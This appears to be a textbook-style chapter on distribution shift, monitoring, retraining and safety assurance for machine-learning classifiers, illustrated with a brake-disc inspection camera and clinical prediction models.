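The data a classifier handles can also change without an attacker. Lamps age, foundries change their iron, and customers change their minds about which cracks matter. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a classifier and the data it receives in use. The classifier's weights stay the same, but its measured error rates may no longer hold.

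### Three kinds of shift

Let x be a photograph and y the true class of the disc. P(x) describes which photographs occur and how often, P(y) describes how common each class is, and P(y | x) is the probability of a class given the photograph. The kinds of shift differ in what changes:

- In an input shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not.
- In a frequency shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y), which describes how discs of each class look, does not.
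- In a concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same photograph can have a different correct answer.

Suppose the factory installs a brighter lamp. The pictures change, but a visible crack still means that the disc is cracked, so this is an input shift. The network can misclassify the new pictures because it learnt from few or no pictures this bright. If the lamp is so bright that faint cracks disappear from the pictures, there is also a concept shift, because a disc that looks flawless is now more likely to be cracked.

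A purer concept shift occurs if a carmaker changes its definition of an acceptable crack. Suppose 100 discs a day have surface cracks shorter than 5 mm. The carmaker used to accept these discs but now wants them rejected. The classifier still passes 98 of them, along with the 2 cracked discs a day that it already missed. It now misses 100 of 200 cracked discs, so its miss rate rises from 2% to 50%, although the photographs, the scores and the number of rejected discs haven't changed.

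### Five times as many cracks

A bad batch of iron can cause a frequency shift. Suppose cracked discs rise from 1% to 5% of the factory's daily 10,000, and the classifier still gets 2% of each class wrong:

| | 1% cracked | 5% cracked |
|---|---|---|
| Cracked discs passed | 2 | 10 |
| Cracked discs rejected | 98 | 490 |
| Sound discs rejected | 198 | 190 |
| Share of rejected discs that are cracked | 33% | 72% |
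| Accuracy | 98% | 98% |

Five times as many cracked discs leave the factory, but engineers who monitor only accuracy would see no change. Someone checking the reject bin might even think the classifier had improved, because a larger share of the discs in it are really cracked.

The classifier's scores are now too low. The odds that a given disc is cracked have risen by a factor of

(5/95) / (1/99) ≈ 5.2

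If a missed crack costs 100 times as much as a false rejection, the factory should therefore lower its rejection threshold from about 1% to about 0.2%. It can do this without retraining the classifier.

The number of rejected discs gives a quick estimate of the new crack rate. If the classifier rejects a share r of all discs and both error rates are still 2%, then

share of discs that are cracked = (r − 0.02) / (0.98 − 0.02)

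On the bad batch, the rejection rate r is 6.8%, which gives an estimated 5% of discs cracked. But a new lamp that raised false rejections from 2% to 5.9% would also lead to 680 rejected discs a day, with no increase in cracked discs. Ultrasonic tests of the rejected discs would show which cause was responsible, because 72% of them would be cracked after the bad batch and only 14% after the change of lamp.

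All this assumes that cracks in the bad batch look like the usual ones. If most are hairline cracks, the miss rate will rise too.

### A sepsis alarm in other hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018, Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

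Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 in documentation and other data from Epic, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the hospital's threshold, the model flagged 33% of the stays with sepsis, and only 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis.

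Distribution shift does not explain the whole gap. One of the researchers says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the team and Epic defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently, and that Epic's definition relied on billing codes. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors who prescribe antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so the model's predictions may partly have reflected that suspicion.

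The Epic sepsis model's performance varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests. *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

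The COVID-19 pandemic then changed the mix of hospital patients everywhere at once. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after. The number of patients fell by 35%, but the number of alerts rose by 43%, from 953 a day to 1,363. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%, partly because hospitals cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker. The study did not measure whether the alerts were correct, but even correct alerts can overwhelm a ward. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained.

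Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 visits and stays in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the first version at every site. But the score at which it caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of cases there. Staff would also have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for every correct warning of sepsis within the next 12 hours. By Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

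### More false alarms without a worse model

The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm to predict which patients will go into hospital or die within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) tracked its performance on more than five million veterans a year. Among patients in the top 10% of risk scores, the share who went into hospital or died fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores, which meant about 18,000 more false alarms.

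The algorithm was no worse at finding the patients who needed attention. It put about 48% of them in the top 10% in both years. But hospital stays and deaths became rarer, falling from 3.8% of patients to 3.0%, while the algorithm still flagged a tenth of everyone. The expected share of correct flags in the later year is therefore

0.48 × 3.0% / 10% ≈ 14%

The frequency shift accounts for nearly the whole decline. Removing the inputs that had changed most did not reduce the drift, which is consistent with this. There was no significant decline before the pandemic. The pandemic changed how veterans used health care, so a drop in hospital stays does not necessarily mean that they were healthier.

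Slower changes matter too. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010. Per 100 patients, it would miss about one more case of sepsis and raise about seven more false alarms among those admitted between 2017 and 2019 than among those from the training period.

### Poor light in Thai eye clinics

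Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that used a Google system to find this damage in photographs of the eye. Before the system was introduced, nurses emailed normal-looking photographs to a specialist and typically waited one to two weeks for an answer.

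The system had learnt from high-quality photographs, so its developers made it reject poor ones. In the clinics, nurses often worked in bad light and photographed dozens of patients an hour. The system rejected more than a fifth of their pictures, according to an MIT Technology Review article about the study by Beede and colleagues. Those patients had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse said the clinic had screened only ten patients in its first two hours.

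Leaving a bad picture unclassified is safer than guessing, but the item must then be checked some other way. If the disc classifier left a fifth of its pictures unclassified, the factory would have 2,000 discs a day to check.

The system read usable pictures well. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) studied 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The system found 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked its work, and gave about as many false alarms as they did. The study excluded patients if staff could not photograph both eyes, so it does not measure how well the system would serve everyone who comes to a clinic.

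### Detecting one strange disc or a gradual change

A softmax classifier has to choose a known class even for an object that belongs to none of them, such as a glove, so engineers add separate checks. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a survey of 94 studies of monitoring. Data validation checks for broken inputs, such as a missing or completely black picture. Out-of-distribution detection checks for single inputs unlike the training data. Drift detection compares whole batches of inputs.

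A simple out-of-distribution detector takes a measurement from each picture, such as a signal inside the network, and calculates

distance = |measurement − training average| / standard deviation in training

If the measurement follows a bell curve, a detector that flags distances above 3 will flag about 27 ordinary discs a day. Lowering the limit to 2 raises that to about 455. Real detectors combine many measurements, but the same trade-off applies.

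Such a detector relies on dangerous inputs looking unusual in whatever it measures. A glove probably does, but a new kind of crack may not, because a network that was never trained to recognise it may produce almost the same internal signals as for a sound disc. The detector can also flag a harmless new coating on which cracks are still clearly visible.

Drift monitors can detect much smaller changes because they average over many discs. If the brightness of individual pictures has a standard deviation of 5 levels, the average of 10,000 pictures has a typical chance error of 0.05 levels. If the lamp fades by 0.2 levels, the change is four times the chance error and sets off an alarm, although the classifier probably works as well as before. Leest and colleagues report that statistical tests raise too many alerts unless engineers specify which changes are normal. Averaging can also hide a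 serious problem in a small group, such as the 30 discs a day with hairline cracks.

A statistical alarm doesn't identify the cause. If the pictures become darker, the factory should replace the lamp if it is failing, perhaps retrain the classifier if a supplier has changed the coating, or undo a software update if it altered the colours. Leest and colleagues therefore recommend connecting the monitor to information about the rest of the system, such as maintenance records. They found that engineers often set such rules by personal judgement and record them only in chat messages or private notes.

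In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested monitors that don't need correct labels. Their model predicted deaths in seven Toronto hospitals, using the records of 143,049 patients. They first compared several detectors on artificial changes, and chose one that checks for changes in the model's outputs. On real records, the detector caught a change in how often one hospital ordered two laboratory tests. It found no shift when they treated the whole pandemic period as one block, but found one in April 2020 when they compared 14 days at a time. Whether a monitor raises an alarm can therefore depend on the length of the period being compared.

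Monitoring the photographs or scores would not detect the carmaker's new definition of a crack, because neither changes. The engineers would learn of it only if someone told them or if they checked the classifier's answers against new labels.

### Why correct labels arrive late

The factory labels rejected discs quickly by testing them with ultrasound. It may get a label for a passed disc only when the disc breaks on the road months later, and most passed discs never get one.

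The engineers could test 100 randomly chosen passed discs a day. With 2 missed cracks among 9,704 passed discs, they would find one about every 49 days. After the bad batch of iron, with 10 missed cracks among 9,320 passed discs, they would need about nine days on average to find the first, and by then about 90 cracked discs would have left the factory. Testing the passed discs with the highest scores for "cracked" would usually find misses sooner, but it would not find cracked discs with low scores.

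In hospitals, a model's warnings can change the labels. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) examines what happens when doctors act on a warning and prevent the illness. Suppose 100 patients would become seriously ill without treatment, the model warns about 60 of them, and treatment saves 30 of those 60. The records then show 70 serious illnesses, of which the model predicted 30. It appears to have predicted 43% of serious illnesses instead of 60%, and the 30 patients it helped to save count as false alarms.

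Alerts can also make a classifier look more accurate than it is. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection if doctors ordered a laboratory culture and antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, and the patient could then count as a correct prediction. The team checked for this and found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after hospitals introduced the new version. But the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version, so the comparison doesn't show what the records would look like without alerts.

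*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends randomised trials, in which some hospitals or wards use the model and others do not. A trial measures whether patients do better, which matters more than whether the predictions match the records.

### Retraining on the classifier's own decisions

Retraining on recent data is the obvious response to a shift. Subasri and colleagues simulated it on past records and found that updating their model when the monitor detected a shift worked better than updating at fixed intervals. They report that this raised the AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with leaving the model alone. That figure warrants caution because an AUC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, little better than guessing, although it had scored between 0.75 and 0.87 on various groups of patients.

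Retraining also reopens every earlier stage of the workflow to mistakes and attacks. Ashmore and colleagues write that engineers can build a new version offline, or the system can update itself while it runs. Offline updates let engineers examine the data and test the result.

The main difficulty is that the classifier now helps to choose and label its own training data. Suppose a worn mould causes a new kind of crack in 20 discs a day, and the classifier rejects 4 of them. The factory tests the rejected discs and labels them correctly, but labels every passed disc "sound" without testing it. Sixteen of the 20 enter the new training data with the wrong label, so the next network learns to give such discs a score of about 0.2 for "cracked". With a threshold of 0.5, it passes all 20. The following round of training contains no correctly labelled example, and the score falls to zero. The held-out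 data come from the same records and contain the same labelling errors, so the miss rate seems to improve.

With a threshold of 1%, the next network would reject all 20 discs, and the factory would test them and correct their labels. A more general remedy is to test a random 1% of passed discs, about 97 a day, and give each one 100 times the weight in training. With 16 missed discs a day, the engineers would find one about every six days. The weighted data would represent all passed discs fairly, though the estimates would be rough at first.

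An attacker can exploit automatic labels too. A worker could paint yellow dots on discs with faint cracks that the classifier already passes. The factory would label them "sound" and add them to the next training set, which would plant a backdoor. Someone misled the malware-checking service VirusTotal in a similar way by submitting many altered samples of one ransomware family.

The factory can make this harder by never treating the classifier's verdict as a label and by limiting how many examples can come from one shift, worker or supplier. It should also keep a trusted set of old discs, labelled by ultrasound, that no new data can replace. If a new version does worse on that set, either the new data are bad or the network has forgotten something it learned earlier. Subasri and colleagues found such forgetting when they trained for longer periods.

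### Releasing an update and taking it back

The engineers can first run the new version in shadow mode, where it judges every disc but does not control the gate. They need to test only the discs on which the two versions disagree, perhaps 200 a day. Suppose the old version misses 2 cracked discs a day, and the tests show that the new one catches 1 of these but misses 3 others, for a total of 4 misses a day. This comparison requires relatively few tests, but it cannot reveal cracks that both versions miss.

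The hospitals in the 2026 sepsis study kept calculating the first version's scores in the background after the second version took over the alerts. This let the researchers compare both versions on the same patients.

If the shadow test goes well, the new version can control the gate for one shift a day, then for more. Before the first shift, the engineers should write down what would make them stop, such as a reject rate above 5% or a missed crack in the daily sample. To roll back, they need the old weights, threshold, converted file and image-processing software. The factory should also set aside the data collected since the update until someone has checked it.

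Rolling back to the previous version helps if the update caused the problem. If the world has changed, the old version may be just as bad, and the factory needs a way to work without the classifier, such as sending every disc to ultrasound. The University of Michigan had no better version to return to in April 2020, so it paused the alerts. Wong and colleagues argue that hospitals using such systems need to be able to assess and disable them quickly.

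A 2022 US law allows manufacturers of medical devices to submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises such devices. Under FDA guidance, the plan should describe the intended changes, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but other significant changes may still need one. In 2025, Subasri and colleagues still considered it unclear which parts of a continually learning system may change after authorisation.

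The factory could write the same kind of plan for its brake discs, even though they are not medical devices. The plan might allow monthly retraining on new photographs if the new version passes the test on the trusted discs and a week in shadow mode. It should not allow a new definition of an acceptable crack as a routine update, because the engineers would first have to relabel the old photographs and test discs.

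## Can the safeguards at each stage be combined into a case that the classifier is safe and secure?

By now the disc factory may have ultrasonic labels, hashes, a signed training record, a held-out test, a drift monitor and a plan for updates. Each deals with some weaknesses, but the plant manager can't tell from the list whether the camera is safe enough to use. Engineers address that question with an assurance case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. If it deals only with safety, they call it a safety case.

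### Evidence at six stages

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for building a safety case for a machine-learnt component. Engineers work through the method's six stages alongside development, and go back to earlier stages when a test fails.

| Stage | What the engineers have to show |
|---|---|
| Scoping | Which of the whole system's safety requirements the component must meet, and in what surroundings |
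| Safety requirements | How those requirements translate into measurable performance and robustness |
| Data management | That the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced |
| Model learning | That the type of model, its settings and the training process suit the requirements |
| Model verification | That the model meets each requirement on data its developers never saw |
| Model deployment | That it still does so in the real system, and that the system stays safe when the model is wrong |

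The process produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked example of a safety case for software that detects pedestrians and triggers a car's emergency brakes.

The requirements have to concern the errors that cause harm. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph, for example, is less dangerous than misreading it as 70 mph, though both count as one error. Mathematical proofs also need to be related to real conditions. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a user learns little about how the network performs in rain from a proof about tiny pixel changes in one picture.

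AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as given, so a factory could follow it correctly and still build a case around the wrong requirement. It also covers security only where an attack could affect safety, which leaves out theft of the model. Hawkins and colleagues published this first version before trying it on planned case studies, and they left some parts of the argument for others to develop, such as how to show that a test platform resembles the real one.

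### The case for the disc camera

Suppose the brake engineers accept one cracked disc leaving the factory every 25 days. The line produces 100 cracked discs a day, so its checks can miss at most one in 2,500, or 0.04%. The camera misses 2%, so it cannot meet this requirement alone.

The factory therefore adds a tap test. A small hammer strikes each disc and a microphone records the sound, because a crack usually changes the pitch at which a disc rings. If the tap test also misses 2% of cracked discs, and its misses are unrelated to the camera's, both checks miss

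0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%

The camera then only has to keep its miss rate to 2%. Under AMLAS, such backup from a component that does not use machine learning can reduce what the engineers must prove about the classifier.

The main claim is that, with this lamp, these disc models and this line speed, no more than one cracked disc in 2,500 reaches a customer, through either accident or tampering. It depends on six smaller claims:

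| Claim | Evidence | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The data cover the discs on this line and have correct labels | Ultrasonic labels and a record of each photograph | Nobody has photographed one kind of crack |
| Nobody has tampered with the photographs, software or weights | Hashes, the training record and the inventory of components | A supplier planted a backdoor before the first hash |
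| The camera misses at most 2% of cracked discs | A separate team's test on 149 cracked discs without a miss | Later discs differ from the test discs |
| The line's computer gives the same verdicts, and in time | Disc-by-disc comparison and timing tests | Somebody installs an untested driver |
| **Weakest link:** the tap test catches 98% of the discs that the camera misses | Tap tests on discs that the camera has missed | The same faint cracks escape both checks |
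| The factory will notice if any of this changes | Daily ultrasonic samples and a drift monitor | A rare kind of crack slowly becomes more common |

The fifth claim is the weakest because its evidence is the hardest to collect. The engineers can quickly measure the tap test's miss rate on ordinary cracked discs, but they need its miss rate on the cracked discs that the camera misses, and there are only two of those a day. To find 149 of them, the engineers would have to test every disc the camera passes with ultrasound for about 75 days.

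Moderate doubts about several claims also add up. If the engineers are 95% sure of each of the six claims and the doubts are unrelated, they should be only about 74% sure that all six are true (0.95⁶).

Some doubts are related, because one piece of evidence can depend on another. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for eye disease whose errors fell by 30% when three specialists decided the correct labels by discussion instead of majority vote. If the disc labels are wrong, the first claim is false and the test behind the third claim is unreliable.

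### When one defence undoes another

Adding more defences to the classifier itself may not strengthen the case, because defences can interfere with one another. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024) describes two ways this happens. One defence may rely on a weakness that another removes. For example, a watermark made of deliberately odd answers works like a backdoor, so a tool that removes backdoors may erase it. A later defence may also overwrite the changes that an earlier one made.

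Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, measured a more surprising conflict. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training under a clean-label attack that added a small sticker-like trigger to 5% of the training pictures.

| Pictures | Backdoor success after ordinary training | Backdoor success after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
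| Handwritten digits | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% |

This is probably because adversarial training makes a network rely less on faint patterns and more on clear ones, and a sticker that predicts the label is a very clear pattern. In the disc factory, the same training could make the network more sensitive to an attacker's dot of yellow paint.

The conflict does not always arise. In its published review of the paper, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020) argued that the finding reflects a difference in the features that the two kinds of network use more than a general trade-off. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks* reports that the result depends on the type and size of the changes used in training, and that adversarial training protects against some triggers. Adversarial training can also make a backdoor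 easier to remove afterwards. Weng and colleagues used trigger reconstruction and then trained the network to ignore the triggers they found. With a complex trigger on CIFAR-10, this defence cut the attack's success from 92.7% to 1.2% in an adversarially trained network, but only from 99.7% to 39.3% in an ordinary one. Some of the difference may be because the poisoned pictures had correct labels in the first case and false ones in the second.

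Adversarial training can also make privacy and fairness worse, according to evidence cited in *Amulet* (2025), which describes software for studying such interactions.

In *Landseer*, Sharma, Agbozo and colleagues (2026) ran the widest test of combined defences so far. They started with 35 published defences. Eleven had no public code, four were for tabular data rather than images, and six had bugs that the team could not fix. They put 11 of the remaining 14 into a common test system and ran more than 700 combinations, all on CIFAR-10 with one network design.

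They compared 15 pairs of defences with earlier studies and found that eight pairs conflicted, meaning that at least one measure of protection became clearly worse. For three of the 15 pairs, at least one earlier study had reached the opposite conclusion, though some of those earlier conclusions were untested predictions.

The stage at which engineers applied a defence also mattered. Adversarial training conflicted with removing backdoors after training, but worked well with filtering out odd examples before it. This doesn't contradict Weng and colleagues, because Sharma and colleagues call a pair conflicting if either defence suffers. When a further defence followed, filtering out odd examples usually worked better before adding a watermark than after, plausibly because a later filter would discard some of the examples that carry the watermark.

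Defences applied before or during training interfered with others in more than 95% of combinations, though this count includes improvements. Some of the smaller effects may be chance, since the team counted changes above 2% as interference but treated differences of up to 3% as normal variation when reproducing published results. The factory should therefore repeat all its tests on the final combination of defences, because testing each one alone doesn't show how they work together.

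### Putting the classifier in a cage

Checks outside the classifier avoid many of these conflicts because they don't alter its weights. Doran suggests adding a second check that acts as "a sort of cage" for the classifier. Tools for detecting doctored photographs often analyse frequencies, meaning how rapidly the brightness varies across a picture, as well as the brightness itself. Doran sees little reason why a check that uses frequencies could not run alongside a classifier, but reports no test of the idea.

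Such a check might detect an attacker's faint pattern. But it uses the same photograph, so if dust on the lens hides a crack, neither check can find it. The tap test is a stronger cage because it measures the disc in a different way.

Simple rules can catch other failures. The factory could reject a "sound" verdict if the picture is too dark or the outline is not a circle of the right size. These rules would catch the failed lamp and the glove, but they cannot find a hairline crack. Unlike the classifier, they have a complete specification, so engineers can test them as ordinary software.

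People can check doubtful cases, but they have limited time. At 30 seconds a disc, one inspector can examine 960 discs in an eight-hour shift, so checking all 9,704 discs that the camera passes each day would take about ten inspectors. Inspectors who examine only rejected discs will find false alarms but no missed cracks. Hawkins and colleagues also warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. Inspectors should therefore see both rejected discs and doubtful passed ones, without being told the classifier's verdicts.

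The system also needs a safe response when its checks disagree. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a Swedish railway system with two separately written programs, which turns the signals red if their results differ. In the disc factory, the gate can divert any disc that either check flags as cracked. If each check wrongly rejects 2% of the sound discs, and the errors are unrelated, diverting these discs raises the number of sound discs rejected from 198 a day with one check to about 392 with both.

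A car is harder to protect this way because it has no reject bin. Braking hard whenever two pedestrian detectors disagree could cause a rear-end collision. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that hands control to a human driver when the light becomes too poor for its pedestrian detector, but this works only if the driver is ready to take over.

### Why two checks can miss the same disc

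The 0.04% miss rate depends on the two checks making unrelated errors. If each check has a miss rate m, and r is the correlation between their misses, then

share of cracked discs that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

When r is 0, the misses are unrelated. When r is 1, both checks miss exactly the same discs.

Correlation can arise even if neither check influences the other. Suppose 5% of cracked discs have very faint cracks. Each check misses 40% of these and none of the others, so each has an overall miss rate of 2%. If their errors on faint cracks are unrelated, they both miss

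0.05 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.008, or 0.8%

This is 20 times the original estimate, only because some discs are hard for both checks.

| How the misses are related | Cracked discs that both miss | Cracked discs shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated (r = 0) | 0.04% | One every 25 days |
| Faint cracks are hard for both (r ≈ 0.39) | 0.8% | Four every five days |
| Strong correlation (r = 0.7) | 1.4% | Seven every five days |
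| Identical (r = 1) | 2% | Two a day |

Knight and Leveson used ordinary software to test the assumption that errors are unrelated. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After passing an acceptance test of 200 cases, the programs ran on the same one million random cases.

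Six of the 27 programs never failed, and all of them were right in more than 99% of cases. Yet in some cases, eight programs failed together. If their errors had been unrelated, the chance of such a case in a million tests would have been only about one in 5,000, even if every program had failed 1% of the time. The engineer Jack Ganssle's blog quotes the researchers' conclusion that independence can be rejected at the 99% confidence level.

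In this experiment, a program failed on a case if any of its 241 results was wrong. Two programs could therefore fail on the same case with different answers, and comparing them would have revealed the disagreement. Comparison gives the disc factory less protection because there are only two classes, so two checks that both misclassify a disc always agree.

Neural networks share errors too. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found strongly correlated errors between two networks on CIFAR-10. The 10% error rate and 10.7% disagreement rate in Summers and Dinneen's experiment mean that two of their networks were both wrong on at least

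(10% + 10% − 10.7%) / 2 ≈ 4.7%

of the test pictures, compared with 1% if their errors had been unrelated. Those networks had the same design and training data, so this is close to a worst case. A second network from another supplier would probably share fewer errors, but it might start from the same public pre-trained model.

Improving both models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average on one collection of questions, compared with 13% expected by chance. This agreement was higher between more accurate models. The figures don't transfer directly to the disc checks because they measure how often errors match, not how often both models fail.

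These correlations do not account for an attacker, who can look for a disc that passes both checks. The tap test still helps because the attacker must fool a microphone as well as a camera, but the factory cannot calculate the risk by multiplying the two miss rates.

### What standards and laws require

Several official texts now cover parts of such a case, but none gives a miss rate that a classifier must achieve.

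In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, which applies to AI installed in road vehicles. It would apply to a pedestrian detector but not to a camera in a brake factory. It covers safety requirements, data, testing and monitoring in use, and calls for an assurance argument that connects them.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, covers functional safety and AI in any industry. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements. It divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess the first with existing safety standards, the second needs additional methods, and no adequate set of methods is known for the third. The report also covers using conventional safety functions to protect equipment that AI controls, which is the idea behind the cage. The successor to TR 5469, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to set requirements.

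Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. They must also take suitable measures against data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. If a system keeps learning while in use, they must limit the risk that its own biased outputs become its future training data. The article lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness.

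These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The disc camera is probably not a high-risk system, because the Act does not list the inspection of car parts and leaves vehicles mainly to their own approval rules.

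The voluntary principles from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommend that organisations analyse threats, secure their data and suppliers, and plan for the model to fail. The disc factory's case can draw on them for security claims, which AMLAS largely leaves out.

### Can a classifier be certified for a critical function?

In 2022 Doran argued that a neural network can't be guaranteed to work correctly or to meet its safety-related quality requirements, because it has no full specification to check it against. Safety certification requires engineers to demonstrate both. Certification bodies don't want to block legitimate innovation, so they help companies find an acceptable way to contain the classifier's errors.

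In an older paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reach a similar conclusion for all software. They argue that statistical tests cannot establish the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need. By the earlier calculation, such a test of the disc classifier could take 34,000 years. Butler and Finelli add that redundancy does not avoid the problem, because experiments cannot show that separately written programs fail independently at such low rates.

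The opposing view is that certification has never relied on failure counts alone. Engineers certify ordinary software partly on evidence of how it was specified, built and checked, and AMLAS extends this approach to machine learning. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency as the agency's first usable guidance for safety-related machine learning that assists a human. It also lists a scheme from LNE, the French national testing laboratory, that certifies the processes a company uses to develop machine learning.

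These examples support certifying classifiers for limited roles. The aviation guidance is for systems that assist people, and the French scheme assesses a company's process, which can be sound even if a particular classifier is not. A good process is also weaker evidence for a neural network than for ordinary software, because a reviewer cannot compare a network with its specification line by line, as they can with ordinary code. The sceptics therefore have the better argument when a classifier is the only protection against a fatal accident.

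The case is much stronger when the classifier is one of several checks and the system has a safe fallback. The disc factory could realistically collect evidence for a combined miss rate of 0.04%, provided that it tests both checks on the same cracked discs. If those tests show that 0.8% of cracked discs get past both checks, the factory can send the doubtful discs to ultrasound or use a better second check. A car that relies on one camera to detect pedestrians has no comparable second check or fallback.
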